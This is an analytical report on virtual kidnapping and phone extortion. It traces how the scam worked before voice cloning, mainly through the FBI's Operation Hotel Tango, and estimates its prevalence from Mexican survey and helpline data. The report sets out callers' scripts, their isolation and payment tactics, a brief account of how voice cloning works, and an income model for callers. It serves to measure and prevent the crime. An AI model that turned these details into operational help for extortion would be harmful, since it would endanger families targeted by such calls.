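# Measuring how much AI adds to virtual kidnapping and other extortion by phone

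## How virtual kidnapping worked before voice cloning

In virtual kidnapping, a caller phones someone, falsely claims to hold their child, spouse or parent, and demands a ransom before the family can check. The supposed hostage is elsewhere, such as at school, at work or at a party, and the caller usually doesn't know where. Often the caller doesn't know the hostage's name either until a relative says it.

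Virtual kidnapping is much older than voice-cloning software. *FBI warns Californians to not fall for a female caller* (Jakobs, 2017) reported that American police had known about the crime for at least two decades. *Mexico Tactical Adaptations in Virtual Kidnapping* (Reed and Stewart, 2013), an analysis for the private intelligence firm Stratfor, traced it back well over ten years in parts of Latin America and Asia.

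Most of what the public knows about English-language virtual kidnapping comes from one FBI investigation, Operation Hotel Tango, and much of that comes from one agent, Erik Arbuthnot of the Los Angeles office, who has repeatedly described the calls to reporters. The rest comes from indictments, testimony at a sentencing, and parents' memories of the calls. These accounts match on the main points but sometimes differ on details.

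### What counts as virtual kidnapping

The term "virtual kidnapping" is slightly inaccurate. The Spanish judge González Uriel (2022) points out in *Los secuestros virtuales* that kidnapping in Spain's criminal code has two parts: detaining or locking up a person, then setting a condition for their release. A virtual kidnapper does only the second. Reed and Stewart note that fake kidnappings usually bring in smaller ransoms than real ones, but they need no safe house and nobody to feed a captive, they pay out faster, and the police have a harder time finding the caller. The caller has less time than a gang with a real hostage, though, because the scheme fails as soon as somebody reaches the relative.

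The family emergency scam, also known as the distress scam or grandparent scam, is similar to virtual kidnapping. A supposed relative in trouble, or someone acting for them, asks for money for something like bail or a hospital bill, but no captor makes threats. Arbuthnot makes the same distinction in AARP's *FBI Officials Discuss Virtual Kidnappings*, a podcast episode from the American advocacy group for older people. He explains that the FBI gives virtual kidnappings to its violent crime investigators because the callers threaten to cut off fingers or sell a daughter to traffickers, which lottery scammers and fake tax collectors don't do. Some calls have elements of both scams. Dawn's *Kidnapping goes virtual in New York* describes one in which a relative has supposedly hurt himself in a car crash with a gang member, who won't let him go to the hospital until someone pays for the damage.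 This call probably counts as a virtual kidnapping, though narrowly, because a captor sets the terms.

In a different crime also called virtual kidnapping, the callers trick the supposed hostage into dropping out of contact before they phone the family. Reed and Stewart describe the case of a Guatemalan woman staying in the Mexican resort of Playa del Carmen in December 2013. A man claiming to belong to Los Zetas, a feared cartel, phoned her at her hotel, threatened her, and told her to move to a particular hotel in Cancún. Three other people, including a Mexican citizen serving in the U.S. Marines, were in the rooms next to hers because the same group had ordered them there by phone. The callers told those three that the woman worked for the gang, and told her to collect personal details from them, presumably to use when phoning their families. The scheme ended when two of the four stopped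 obeying and went to the federal police.

In *We Have Your Daughter*, Kushner (2022) recounts a similar story from Arbuthnot about a California mechanic and his wife on holiday in Tijuana. The caller sent the husband out in a taxi to buy a prepaid phone and throw away his own, then sent the wife to a different hotel. Each came to believe that the cartel was holding the other, and each rang the other's family to beg for ransom money. The scam lasted almost eight hours and ended when two FBI agents came to the wife's door. Gangs can also isolate the supposed hostage without threatening him. Frank Abagnale, the fraud expert on the AARP podcast, describes a hotel guest in Mexico who was told by the front desk that he had won a day's fishing. Once his boat was out of signal range, the gang phoned his wife, who called the hotel, got no answer from his room, and paid.

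This variant needs to be counted separately because the usual defense, checking on the relative, doesn't work against it. The family will find that the relative really is missing, and may well hear the relative's real voice, frightened and sincere, asking for the money.

The term has since broadened further. In the FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025), it covers text messages sent with a doctored photo of the supposed hostage, even if there is no call.

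Lawyers disagree about whether virtual kidnapping is fraud or extortion. In the Spanish and Argentine law that González Uriel compares, fraud means deceiving people so that they hand over money by mistake, while extortion means frightening them into it. A virtual kidnapper does both. In March 2005 one chamber of the national criminal appeals court in Buenos Aires ruled that such a call was extortion, because the whole purpose of the lie was to intimidate. In June 2006 another chamber of the same court ruled that it was fraud, because a caller who holds no hostage can never carry out the threat.

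González Uriel classifies virtual kidnapping as extortion rather than fraud, and he seems to be right. A threat can frighten a parent whether or not the danger is real, and Spanish courts already treat a robber's imitation pistol as intimidation for the same reason. The Argentine scholar Galpern, whom he cites, adds that a parent who was merely mistaken could just call the child, but the threats stop the parent from doing so. The label matters to defendants because extortion carries the heavier sentence. American prosecutors have used both. The charges against the main caller in Operation Hotel Tango include extortion conspiracy and wire fraud, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Mexican National Charged in Fake Kidnapping Ransom Extortion Scheme*.

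### Operation Hotel Tango

The "HT" stands for hostage taking. According to Kushner, the case began in the summer of 2015, when a detective called the FBI about a string of fake kidnappings in Beverly Hills. (CBS News' *Authorities Warn Virtual Kidnapping Scams Are On The Rise*, an Associated Press story, reports that the FBI was looking into a spurt of cases from 2013.) Nobody knew who was making the calls, and Arbuthnot's colleagues had not taken such cases seriously. They told him that they handled the real kidnappings.

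The callers were prisoners in Mexico City. Ismael Brito Ramirez, whom prosecutors accuse of running the scheme, was born in Mexico, came to the United States as a child and learned English at school in Houston. After he got into crime, American authorities deported him to Mexico, where by Arbuthnot's account he took part in real kidnappings for ransom before he went to prison. In 2018 a Houston grand jury charged him over calls to people in Texas, California and Idaho, nearly 40 of them, in the late summer and autumn of 2015.

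Arbuthnot learned that inmates stood around in prison hallways with headphones in, dialing number after number on smuggled cell phones, a more casual operation than the boiler room he had first pictured. Jakobs reported that prisoners typically bribed guards to get the phones. Arbuthnot thinks the crime takes too many hours for what it brings in to be worthwhile for anyone free to do something else, but prisoners have the time. They also have little to fear from a conviction, which is partly why the FBI put so much of its effort into public warnings.

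The scheme needed somebody on the outside, and in Houston that was Yanette Rodriguez Acosta, who collected cash from victims, kept a share and wired the rest to Mexico. Kushner describes her as Brito Ramirez's girlfriend. She pleaded guilty in February 2018 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, and a federal judge sentenced her to 88 months in prison.

A second prisoner, Julio Manuel Reyes Zuniga of San Pedro in Los Angeles, had been in a Mexican prison since 1996 for two murders. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *San Pedro Man Extradited to Face Charges* that he and others ran the same kind of calls from September 2015 to June 2018.

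### The call from start to finish

Jakobs describes callers looking up a city's area code and dialing prefix, then ringing the numbers in sequence. They favored wealthy areas. Arbuthnot listed Santa Barbara, Beverly Hills, West Los Angeles and Montgomery County, Texas, in Santa Barbara Independent's *Kidnap Scam* (2016). Most of these calls failed. Either nobody answered, or the person who did hung up because they had no daughter or she was at home with them.

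Those who picked up heard a girl or a young woman screaming for help. In the Hotel Tango calls this was a recording. Arbuthnot told AARP that the prisoners got girlfriends, friends or relatives in the United States to cry "Help me, Mommy!" in English, and then played the same plea on each new call. Four or five sobbed words could come from almost anybody's daughter, and Kushner, who listened to one of these recordings, describes them as generic and made to catch as many people as possible.

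Some callers seem to have used a live accomplice instead of a recording. In New York, the police and the FBI described a second young woman who screamed in the background while the caller talked, according to NBC New York's *FBI, NYPD Warn of “Virtual Kidnapping” Scam Calls*. Kathie Gross, a mother who told her story to AARP, asked the voice where she was, and the voice replied that she thought she was on the freeway and that there were no windows. A recording could have answered her question only by luck, so somebody was probably acting the part live.

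The scam depended on the parent's reply. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Woman Sentenced in Virtual Kidnapping Extortion Scheme* describes a gasping voice that called for "mom" or "dad", and parents who often answered with their child's name without realizing that they had just told it to the caller. The caller then used it. In KQED's *As Mexico Phone Kidnapping Scam Grows, FBI Launches 'Operation Hang Up'*, a Los Angeles mother identified as Sara said one of her daughters' names while trying to calm the screaming woman enough to understand her. Audrey Tognotti, a Santa Barbara woman on holiday in Paris in 2016, cried out "Addy!" and heard a man reply that he had her Addy. After that, it hardly occurred to these parents that the caller might be guessing. Kushner adds that panicked people went on to offer more, such as a surname or a home address, which the caller could look up during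 the call.

The threats came next, always from a man who had taken over the phone. In the two cases where parents left cash in Houston, he told them that their daughters had witnessed a crime and would lose their fingers if the parents disobeyed. The story about the crime explained why a gang would take an ordinary teenager. Courthouse News reported that at Acosta's sentencing, one mother recalled the caller asking how much her daughter's life cost her. Another said that she had offered her jewelry, her car and herself in exchange for her 13-year-old son. She heard a scream and thought the man had cut off her son's fingers.

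Parents could take the call seriously without being sure the voice was their child's. According to CBS News, O.C. Smith, a Los Angeles police sergeant, got one of these calls on the freeway. He didn't recognize the voice that screamed "Daddy", but he couldn't take the chance that it was his daughter. He bargained the ransom down from $1 million to $350 but never paid it. While bargaining, he flagged down officers from a neighboring city, who called the school for him.

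Smith escaped the scam by checking the caller's story, and after the opening threat, callers spent the rest of the call trying to stop victims from doing that. Victims in the Hotel Tango case stayed on speakerphone for hours while they drove from bank to bank, because the caller had threatened to rape or kill the child if the call ended. When Audrey Tognotti's husband muted his phone for a few seconds, the caller yelled at him never to do it again. The method had changed very little by July 2021, when a New Jersey father whom Kushner calls Richard Mendelstein had to read out the name of every street he drove down and declined his wife's calls. After wiring the money, he looked at his texts and found one saying that his daughter was fine.

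Sara did get a text from her daughter during the call. It asked, "did you pay it?" The daughter meant a college bill.

The Tognotti case shows how long the belief could last, even against good evidence. The callers convinced Audrey, in Paris, that they had her ten-year-old, while convincing Mike, in Santa Barbara, that they had Audrey. Early in his own call, Mike sent his older daughter to fetch the ten-year-old from ballet class, and the girl was with him from then on. After he had paid, a policeman who suspected a hoax phoned Audrey and then handed the phone to Mike, who told her that their daughter was standing right there. Audrey didn't believe him, and she still wasn't convinced after he put the girl on the phone. She wondered whether the strangers helping her in Paris might be part of the plot. A photo on Facebook finally persuaded her.

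Victims usually paid by wire, through Western Union or MoneyGram, to someone in Mexico. Jakobs reported that callers typically asked for $2,000 or less because of legal limits on larger transfers across the border, though some victims wired twice that. Mike Tognotti's caller wanted the evidence destroyed and told him to tear up the receipt next to the phone, where the caller could hear it. Tognotti crumpled it loudly instead and kept it. According to Kushner, couriers in Mexico City picked up the wired money and brought it to Brito Ramirez in prison. Prosecutors say Reyes Zuniga and his helpers also took iPhones and iPads, which victims bought in shops and left at a specified place.

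Large ransoms were hard to collect. Arbuthnot describes a Texas victim who, when the caller asked how much money was available right away, answered $25,000 in cash. Wiring that much to Mexico in an afternoon would run into trouble with anti-laundering rules, and the daughter might call home in that time. So the caller had the money left in a trash can at a school near Houston, and Acosta drove over in her father's truck to get it. Footage from the school's good security cameras led investigators to her, and she led them to the prison. Kushner dates the Texas calls to 2017, but the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Woman Charged in Virtual Kidnapping Scheme* (2017) puts the two cash drops on September 17 and 30, 2015, which fits the other facts of the case.

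Once the money arrived, the caller told the parents to phone their child or to go and wait somewhere the child would supposedly turn up. Some callers rang again to say the payment had not come through and to ask for more. One couple in the Houston case went to the middle school the caller had named. When they couldn't find their son there or reach him by phone, they began searching nearby dumpsters for his body.

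### Valerie Sobel's call

Valerie Sobel, who runs a charitable foundation in Los Angeles, answered a call from an unknown number in 2015. A man told her he had her daughter's finger and asked whether she wanted the rest of her in a body bag. Then she heard a young woman crying for her mother and saying she was terrified.

The Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* gives the fullest account of what followed. The man directed Sobel street by street through her part of the city to a place where she could wire money. Kushner adds that he forbade her to take other calls. She sent $4,000, and he told her how many pieces to tear the receipt into. She then called her daughter Simone repeatedly for hours before Simone called back, puzzled by all the messages. Sobel told the Associated Press that she was in bad shape for days.

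Accounts of the call differ on whether the man knew Simone's name from the start. In both of the 2017 reports, he uses it in his opening line. In Kushner's version, five years later, he says only "your daughter". If he did open with the name, he had looked Sobel up beforehand rather than calling her at random. But people tend to simplify the order of events when they retell a frightening experience, and she may have said the name herself without remembering it, as so many others did. Sobel thought that the callers had obtained a recording of Simone's voice, perhaps from her voicemail, and altered it. The recordings that Arbuthnot describes would not have required either step.

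### Who got the calls, and what the callers knew

The people who made these calls ten years earlier often knew much more about their victims. Stratfor's *Virtual Kidnappings Taking Advantage of Panic* (2006) describes criminals in shopping malls who offered teenagers the chance to win an iPod or an Xbox. The entry form asked for a home address, a phone number and the parents' names. Reed and Stewart, who place the scheme in upscale malls in Mexico, say the gang waited until the teenager had gone into a movie theater, where phones are off, and then called the parents. Arbuthnot told the Santa Barbara Independent that resort employees sold scammers the emergency contacts guests had written down at check-in.

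This took work for each family, and many callers in Mexico skipped it. Reed and Stewart mention gangs who called people at random, often from prison pay phones, and tried to draw out family details during the call. Lippert's *Virtual Kidnappings*, written from Mexico City for CBS News in about 2008, describes the complete routine: the caller dials a random number, a child or an adult pretending to be one screams, the parent blurts out the child's name, and a man comes on with a list of demands. So the cold call with a scream had been used in Spanish for years before 2015.

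Callers had also targeted people in the United States, but only those who spoke Spanish. In the earliest cases Arbuthnot knows of, from before about 2006, callers told Mexican families living there that a relative back home had been kidnapped or jailed. *Four Members Of Virtual Kidnapping Ring Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Diego, describes a ring that targeted Spanish speakers from Mexico and Central America who were not U.S. citizens. Four of its members pleaded guilty in July 2014. Their case came three years before Acosta's, although the FBI told reporters in 2017 that Acosta's would be the first federal prosecution for virtual kidnapping. Reed and Stewart describe a ring in Tijuana and San Diego, very likely the same one, that picked a community and called whoever was in it, doing almost no research on them first.

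In 2015, the calls shifted from Spanish to English. Spanish-speaking callers had to guess which area codes might reach someone who understood them, such as 213 for East Los Angeles. An English speaker like Brito Ramirez could call anyone in the country. KQED reported that the callers often spoke English because they had once lived in the United States, and deportation had put some of them in Mexican prisons alongside people who already knew the scam. Arbuthnot says the FBI went from a couple of cases a month to thousands of calls across the country. His comparison is loose, since a case isn't the same as a call, but the pool of possible victims had clearly grown enormously. The new callers knew less about each person they called and compensated by calling more people.

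Some callers still researched their victims, though, and social media made this easier. Vice's *Mexican Cartels Are Using Social Media Apps to Commit Virtual Kidnappings* described callers in Mexico using social media by 2014 to make their claims more believable. William Hayes, who led robbery and homicide investigations for the Los Angeles police, told the Los Angeles Times that most callers there picked an area code and kept dialing, but some had first studied the victim's relatives online.

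A careful version of the crime could be very convincing without a cloned voice. AARP's *'Virtual Kidnapping' Terrorizes People Across the U.S* describes two sisters in the Los Angeles area who both got calls on the same night in June 2019. The caller had faked his caller ID, so the older sister's phone displayed the younger one's name, number and photo. He knew both women's names. Behind him she could hear what sounded like a woman moaning through a gag, a sound that reveals very little about who is making it. She sent four payments by app within 20 minutes. Meanwhile, her sister was paying another man for the older sister's safety.

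González Uriel describes prison inmates in Chile who rang Spanish landlines at random and claimed to have kidnapped a relative. They faked sobs and wails in the background and kept up a stream of threats and insults until the victim had sent the money. All they had to work with was a stock of Spanish phone numbers and a shared language. The calls closely resembled those from Mexico City, which suggests that the conditions (idle prisoners, smuggled or tolerated phones, a richer country where people speak the same language) matter more than any one mastermind. In a targeted case in eastern Europe in about 2011, Matt Tonello, the policeman who helped the Tognottis, and other U.S. Marine reservists handed in their phones at a crossing between Hungary and Romania. Someone copied the data, and their parents back home began to get calls saying that their sons had been kidnapped.

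### What voice cloning is

Voice cloning is software that generates speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. Developers train a model on recordings of many speakers, and the model learns to represent what someone says separately from the features that make the voice recognizable, such as pitch, timbre and accent. The software then computes a numerical description of a new speaker's voice from a sample and uses it to produce sentences the speaker never said, either from typed text or by converting another person's speech. Early systems needed hours of clean audio of the speaker, but later ones can work with seconds. A caller who knows whose parent will answer and has found a recording of the child can use this software to imitate the child's voice, instead of relying on a stranger's scream.

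How many families pay because they heard their own child's voice, who would otherwise have hung up?

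## How common the calls were

Measuring how much AI adds to these calls requires a count of the calls made before voice cloning, and nobody has a complete one. Some published figures count calls made, while others count people who received one, complaints filed or cases investigated. Reporters and officials often quote one of these figures as if it were another.

Prisoners in Operation Hotel Tango called far more people than answered and heard the scream. Some of those who heard it went to the police, who opened a case for only some of the complaints. Only phone companies could count all the calls made, including unanswered ones, and only a survey can reach people who heard the scream, hung up and told nobody. Complaints and cases are much easier to count, so most published figures are about those.

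### The United States

The American figures come from reporting on one wave of calls, not from regular counts. Arbuthnot's figure of thousands of calls, the hundreds of targets in the Los Angeles Times and the nearly 40 people in the Houston charges don't necessarily conflict. Prisoners could have dialed thousands of numbers and frightened hundreds of people, and investigators might have identified only a few dozen of those people well enough to include them in an indictment. But the FBI published no yearly figures for virtual kidnapping, so it's impossible to say whether the calls became more or less common between 2015 and the spread of voice cloning.

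Local police records don't fill the gap, because police often took no report when nobody had paid. Attempted extortion is still a crime, but after a failed call officers had no loss to record and no wire receipt or cash drop to follow. If the number could be traced at all, it usually led to a smuggled phone in another country, and the supposed hostage was safe. Victims also had little reason to insist on a report. A mother whose daughter was sitting next to her when the phone rang probably told her family about the call and didn't pursue it.

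American complaints are a small sample of the calls, and a skewed one because too many of them are about calls that worked. The number of complaints also depends on publicity. After a wave of warnings, more people recognize the call as a known crime and report it, so complaints can rise while the number of calls stays the same. News stories about cloned voices could easily have this effect, so a rise in complaints after them is weak evidence of a rise in crime.

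The Federal Trade Commission and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which publishes yearly counts of complaints and reported losses, have figures on family emergency scams. Those scams involve no captor, so the figures can't substitute for counts of virtual kidnapping.

### Mexico's crime survey

Mexico has the best data because its national statistics institute, INEGI, asks people every year whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported. INEGI has run this survey, called ENVIPE, since 2011. Each edition covers crimes committed in the previous calendar year, so the 2025 edition covers 2024.

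That edition of INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025) used a random sample of 102,076 homes, large enough to give results for every state. Between March 5 and April 30, 2025, one selected adult in each household answered questions about crimes against them personally, and INEGI scaled the answers up to the whole adult population. The survey covers robbery, fraud, threats, extortion and other crimes with a victim who can describe them. It leaves out crimes such as drug trafficking, which often have no victim to interview.

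INEGI estimated 5,971 extortions per 100,000 adults in 2024. Extortion made up 17.1% of the estimated 33.5 million crimes that year, which is about 5.7 million extortions, or roughly one for every seven households. Men reported a higher rate than women (6,621 per 100,000 against 5,425).

According to Consejo Ciudadano (2020), a summary by a citizens' security council in Mexico City, the ENVIPE survey found 5.7 million extortions in 2018. Phone calls made up 92% of them, and only a small minority of victims paid. The survey therefore includes people who heard the threat and hung up, whom American police records miss.

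ENVIPE counts only the extortion calls that people remember, which are fewer than the calls they answered and far fewer than the calls made. Nobody can report a call they didn't answer. People surveyed in March or April also have to remember calls from as long as 15 months earlier, and a 20-second call that came to nothing is easy to forget. Some people may not think of such a call as a crime at all.

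The bigger limitation is that extortion by phone includes much more than virtual kidnapping. A caller may claim to belong to a cartel and demand money to leave a family alone, or threaten to publish intimate photos. INEGI's headline figures combine all of these with protection rackets, in which criminals make a shopkeeper pay to stay in business.

Even so, the long-run figures are useful because they show how much the rate of this kind of crime can change without AI. INEGI's slides for the 2025 edition put the rate at 7,719 extortions per 100,000 adults in 2017 and 5,213 in 2023, a fall of about a third. The rate then rose by 15% in 2024, an increase that INEGI considers statistically significant.

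Nothing in the survey connects the 15% rise to cloned voices, though it coincided with the spread of voice-cloning services that anyone could use, which began in about 2023. Even after the rise, the rate was well below its 2017 level. The number of extortions in Mexico was about 5.7 million in both 2018 and 2024.

The newest edition, published in September 2026, covers 2025. *ENVIPE* (Piz, 2026) gives its main totals as 33.8 million crimes and 23 million victims. The number of crimes had hardly changed from the year before. About 98 of every 100 extortions never led to an investigation, according to *Cifra de víctimas de ilícitos baja, pero sigue impunidad* (Hernández, 2026).

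Earlier results make it hard to believe that the extortion rate has risen 33% since 2018, a figure that unomasuno's *México tiene gran actividad criminal* (2026) attributed to the new edition. INEGI found 37,807 crimes per 100,000 adults in 2018, of which 17.3% were extortion, so the extortion rate that year was about 6,500. A 33% rise would take it to about 8,700 in 2025. The rate was 5,971 in 2024, so it would have had to rise by almost half in a year when the total number of crimes barely changed.

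Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty at the national level. The bigger doubts are about what people remember and what they count as extortion, which a larger sample wouldn't settle. For the share of households with at least one crime victim, INEGI reports margins of error of 1.0% to 1.4% from 2012 to 2021. The margin for extortion alone must be wider, since fewer people report it, and it is wider still for individual states.

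### How few extortions become cases

INEGI's hidden figure is the share of all crimes that victims didn't report or for which prosecutors opened no file, including cases where the respondent didn't specify. For extortion, it was 97.0% in 2024. Only kidnapping had a higher figure, at 98.1%. Impunidad Cero, a Mexican organization that studies impunity, gives 97.4% for extortion in 2021, so the figure was about as high before voice cloning spread.

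*Extorsión bajo el caleidoscopio en México, muchas modalidades y pocas políticas públicas* (Vélez Salas, Vélez Salas and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the extortions of 2021, from the survey to the prosecutors' offices. The study is by a civic group that monitors crime.

| Extortion in Mexico, 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Extortions, estimated from the survey | 4,910,206 |
| Extortions that victims reported to the authorities | 246,138 |
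| Reports that led to a case file, according to victims | 128,976 |
| Case files in official statistics | 8,828 |

There was one official case file for every 556 extortions. Most of the missing cases drop out at the first step, because 95% of victims don't report the crime. At the last step, two counts that are supposed to cover the same files differ by a factor of about 15.

Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano, the group behind the study, attributes the gap to differences in method, but adds that extortion could be measured much better. INEGI points to one likely cause, warning that respondents may have mistaken a written record of their statement for a case file. A victim who leaves the prosecutor's office with a stamped paper could easily believe that an investigation has begun.

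Prosecutors may also be leaving cases uncounted. Some officials told Vélez Salas and colleagues off the record that their office had instructions to take no action on extortion complaints and to leave them out of the official statistics. The researchers couldn't check how widespread this was because only 13 state prosecutors' offices answered their formal requests for information. They add that people often confuse extortion with fraud. A virtual kidnapping could be recorded as either, since even appeal judges have disagreed about which it is.

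If the 8,828 files were all that existed, the true hidden figure for 2021 would be 99.8%, not 97.4%. Anyone estimating the number of crimes from the number of cases would then have to count more than 500 extortions for each case, instead of about 38.

Victims' reasons for not reporting crimes mostly concern the authorities. Across all crimes in 2024, INEGI found that 34.6% of those who didn't report one thought it would be a waste of time, and 14.0% didn't trust the authorities. Around 13% considered the crime unimportant, and about one in ten said they had no evidence. INEGI doesn't break these answers down for virtual kidnapping, but the last two reasons probably matter more there than for most crimes, since the target of a failed call loses no money and has only a phone number as evidence.

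Phone extortion might be slightly less hidden than extortion as a whole. Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano points out that people are more willing to report a phone call than a demand for protection money, which is understandable when the person demanding it knows where their shop is. But the difference can't be large, because phone calls make up most extortions. If they were still 92% of the total in 2024, and no victim of face-to-face extortion got a case file, the hidden figure for phone extortion would be 96.7%, compared with 97.0% for all extortion.

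So few crimes reach the official records that the recorded number can fall while the crime is rising, or vice versa. The case files in this table come from the Consejo Ciudadano summary. The survey rates for 2018 and 2019 are calculated from the total crime rate and the share of crimes that were extortion.

| Year | Extortions per 100,000 adults (survey) | Extortion case files (official records) |
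|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7,719 | 6,143 |
| 2018 | about 6,500 | 6,721 |
| 2019 | about 5,150 | 8,500 |

In two years, the survey rate fell by a third while the number of case files rose by 38%. Vélez Salas and colleagues cite official records to argue that extortion grows every year, but the survey does not support that claim for this period. It looks more likely that victims became more willing to report extortion or prosecutors to record it, or that the mix of extortions shifted toward kinds that are recorded more often.

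Publicity could also help explain rises like this. The Mexican government ran a media campaign about extortion in 2013, and more extortions were reported that year than in any year before. This could mean the campaign succeeded, if the advertisements persuaded more people to report, though the Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano presents it as a failure.

More recent official figures have changed fairly little. Vanguardia's *Persiste extorsión en México* (2026) reports 6,702 extortion victims in prosecutors' records from January to July 2026, or 32 a day, compared with 33 a day in 2025 and 30 a day in 2024. The 2024 rate amounts to about 11,000 victims that year, while ENVIPE's figure for the same year is 5.7 million extortions.

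The state of Jalisco keeps a separate count of phone extortion, which is closer to virtual kidnapping than the national totals. According to MIDE Jalisco's *Extorsiones telefónicas*, a page on the state government's statistics site, the count fell from 571 cases in 2015 to 261 in 2017, then rose to 422 in 2018. It was 542 in 2022, 480 in 2023 and 416 in 2024. The 2025 count was 267 as of early November.

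Recorded cases did not jump after voice cloning arrived, but a few hundred cases a year can't show much about a crime that is 97% hidden. Between 2017 and 2018, phone extortion cases in Jalisco rose by 62% with no new technology to explain it. If the same rise had come in 2023, many people would have attributed it to AI.

### Mexico City's helpline

Consejo Ciudadano, the citizens' council in Mexico City, is the only source that counts virtual kidnapping separately. It runs a phone line and a chat service for people who have received a threatening call, and an app that blocks numbers linked to extortion and fraud. The council's *Juntos contra el fraude y extorsión* breaks down its extortion reports by type for 2019 and for 2020 up to November.

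Virtual kidnapping fell from 24.6% of extortion reports in 2019 to 13.1% in 2020. The chart is easy to misread as showing a rise, because its legend lists 2020 before 2019. The bars for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish someone's intimate pictures, confirm which year is which. They show 6.5% and 0.3%, and the text describes sextortion as a problem that came with the pandemic, so the 6.5% has to be 2020.

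The total number of reports fell as well, from 25,641 in the first eleven months of 2019 to 20,871 in the same months of 2020. (The monthly figures for 2019 add up to 26,424, so the council's count is slightly inconsistent.) Applying the shares to these totals gives about 6,300 reports of virtual kidnapping in 2019 and about 2,700 in 2020, a drop of more than half.

The pandemic probably explains much of this. A virtual kidnapping is hard to fake when the supposed victim is at home, and in 2020 many people were at home all day. Reports of threats, and of callers who claimed to belong to criminal groups, kept much more of their share of the total. The number of virtual kidnappings reported to one helpline more than halved in a year for reasons unrelated to voice cloning.

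Helpline reports are biased differently from police reports. The helpline's campaign told people to hang up, check on the relative and report the call, so it receives many reports from people who lost nothing, and 88% of the extortions reported to it were only attempts. Its callers, who know of the council and are willing to phone it, may also differ from the rest of Mexico's population. The council relaunched its app in November 2019, which could have changed both who reported and how. Calls from numbers that a person's phone blocks also go unreported, because the person never hears them.

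Vocero, a Mexican news site, reported that people made about 3 million reports of extortion calls and messages to the council's helpline between 2007 and 2017. That is more than 270,000 a year, around ten times the council's own figure for 2019. Either reports fell sharply by 2019 or, more plausibly, the two figures count different things.

### What can serve as a baseline

Combining the survey and helpline figures gives a rough number of virtual kidnapping calls that adults in Mexico received and remembered. Multiplying the survey's 5.7 million extortions in 2018 by the helpline's 24.6% share for 2019 gives 1.4 million calls. Multiplying the 4.9 million extortions in 2021 by the 13.1% share for 2020 gives about 640,000. A reasonable guess for the years before voice cloning is therefore between half a million and one and a half million calls a year, or around one for every hundred adults.

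This is a guess at the order of magnitude. It assumes that people who contact a Mexico City helpline get the same mix of extortion calls as everyone else in the country, which nobody has shown. The true number is lower if frightened parents are more likely to phone the helpline than people who got only a vague threat, and higher if people forget most failed calls by the time INEGI interviews them. Case files are not a sound basis for estimating the number of calls either, because the result depends almost entirely on what share of extortion one assumes goes unreported.

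The Mexican rate can't be used to estimate the American one. A prisoner in Mexico City can talk to anyone in Mexico in their own language, and families there have good reason to believe that a gang has taken someone. American families got these calls from a small number of English-speaking inmates, so the number of calls could change sharply when one of them lost his phone. The American evidence is good on how the calls worked, but it supports only a count of "thousands" around 2015 and no yearly figure after that. An estimate for a typical year before voice cloning could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

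Japan's police have for many years counted a family emergency scam known as "ore ore", or "it's me, it's me", in which the caller pretends to be a son or grandson who urgently needs money. Because the scam depends on passing for a particular relative, the counts are a natural baseline for measuring what voice cloning adds to it in Japan. They don't include calls in which a supposed captor demands a ransom.

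Mexico's figures also vary so much that only a large effect would be visible in them. The extortion rate there fell by a third between 2017 and 2019, and reports of virtual kidnapping to the helpline more than halved between 2019 and 2020. If voice cloning had raised the number of calls by 20%, the increase would be impossible to distinguish from changes of this size. A severalfold increase would be hard to miss in the survey if virtual kidnapping made up as much of Mexican extortion as the helpline's reports suggest.

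## How often the calls were paid and what they earned

A virtual kidnapper's income is the product of five quantities:

income = numbers dialed × share answered × share believing × share paying × average payment

Each share is a proportion of the people left from the step before. The share believing is the proportion of people answering the call who thought the caller might really have their relative, and the share paying is the proportion of those believers who sent money.

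Doubling the number of calls, the share that are paid, or the average payment doubles the income if the others stay the same, but changing one often changes another. A caller who spends a morning studying a family online will probably convince more of the people he phones, but he will phone fewer people. If he demands $20,000 instead of $2,000, the parents need longer to collect the money, so the child has more time to call home before they pay.

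The caller didn't control all of these quantities either, since it was luck whether the person who answered had a daughter who was out. But Jakobs reported Arbuthnot's view that a caller who made hundreds of calls would eventually succeed.

### A prisoner's month

Arbuthnot told AARP that a prisoner could make about $10,000 a month. He was speaking loosely, and he didn't say whether this was before or after paying for smuggled phones, bribes and the people who collected the money.

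Suppose a prisoner dials 3,000 numbers in a month, or about 100 a day, and each family that pays sends $1,000 to $2,000. To earn $10,000 that month, he needs 5 to 10 payments, so roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the numbers he dials must end in a payment. The payment size is realistic, since callers usually asked for $2,000 or less, but the 3,000 is a guess. If he dialed 10,000 numbers, the required rate would be 0.1% or lower.

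The table shows each step of one such month, assuming a third of people answer, one in 20 of those believe the caller, and seven families pay $1,500 each, for a total of $10,500.

| Step | People left | Payment rate, counting from this step | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers dialed | 3,000 | 0.23% | $3.50 |
| Answered | 1,000 | 0.7% | $10.50 |
| Believed the caller | 50 | 14% | $210 |
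| Paid | 7 | 100% | $1,500 |

The payment rate for this month could correctly be given as 0.23%, 0.7% or 14%, depending on the step at which counting starts. Published payment rates for phone extortion differ by at least this much, largely for the same reason.

Arbuthnot's figure of $10,000 a month is hard to reconcile with his view that the calls take too much time to attract criminals outside prison, because it is far more than most jobs in Mexico pay. Perhaps several people shared the money, or $10,000 was the total for a good month rather than an average one. But if the time required does keep other criminals out, any tool that reduces the hours of work per payment could attract new callers, even if it doesn't make the calls more convincing.

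### What American victims lost

Captain William Hayes told the Los Angeles Times that Los Angeles police knew of at least 250 calls to city residents, which had cost victims about $114,000. That is an average of about $456 per known call. Beverly Hills police knew of 50 more calls but gave no figure for losses.

The Los Angeles figure of $456 overstates what a caller could expect to earn per answered call. In the illustrative month, an answered call brings in $10.50, and even if the true amount were ten times that, $456 would still be more than four times as high. The most likely reason for the gap is that police reports are skewed toward calls that worked.

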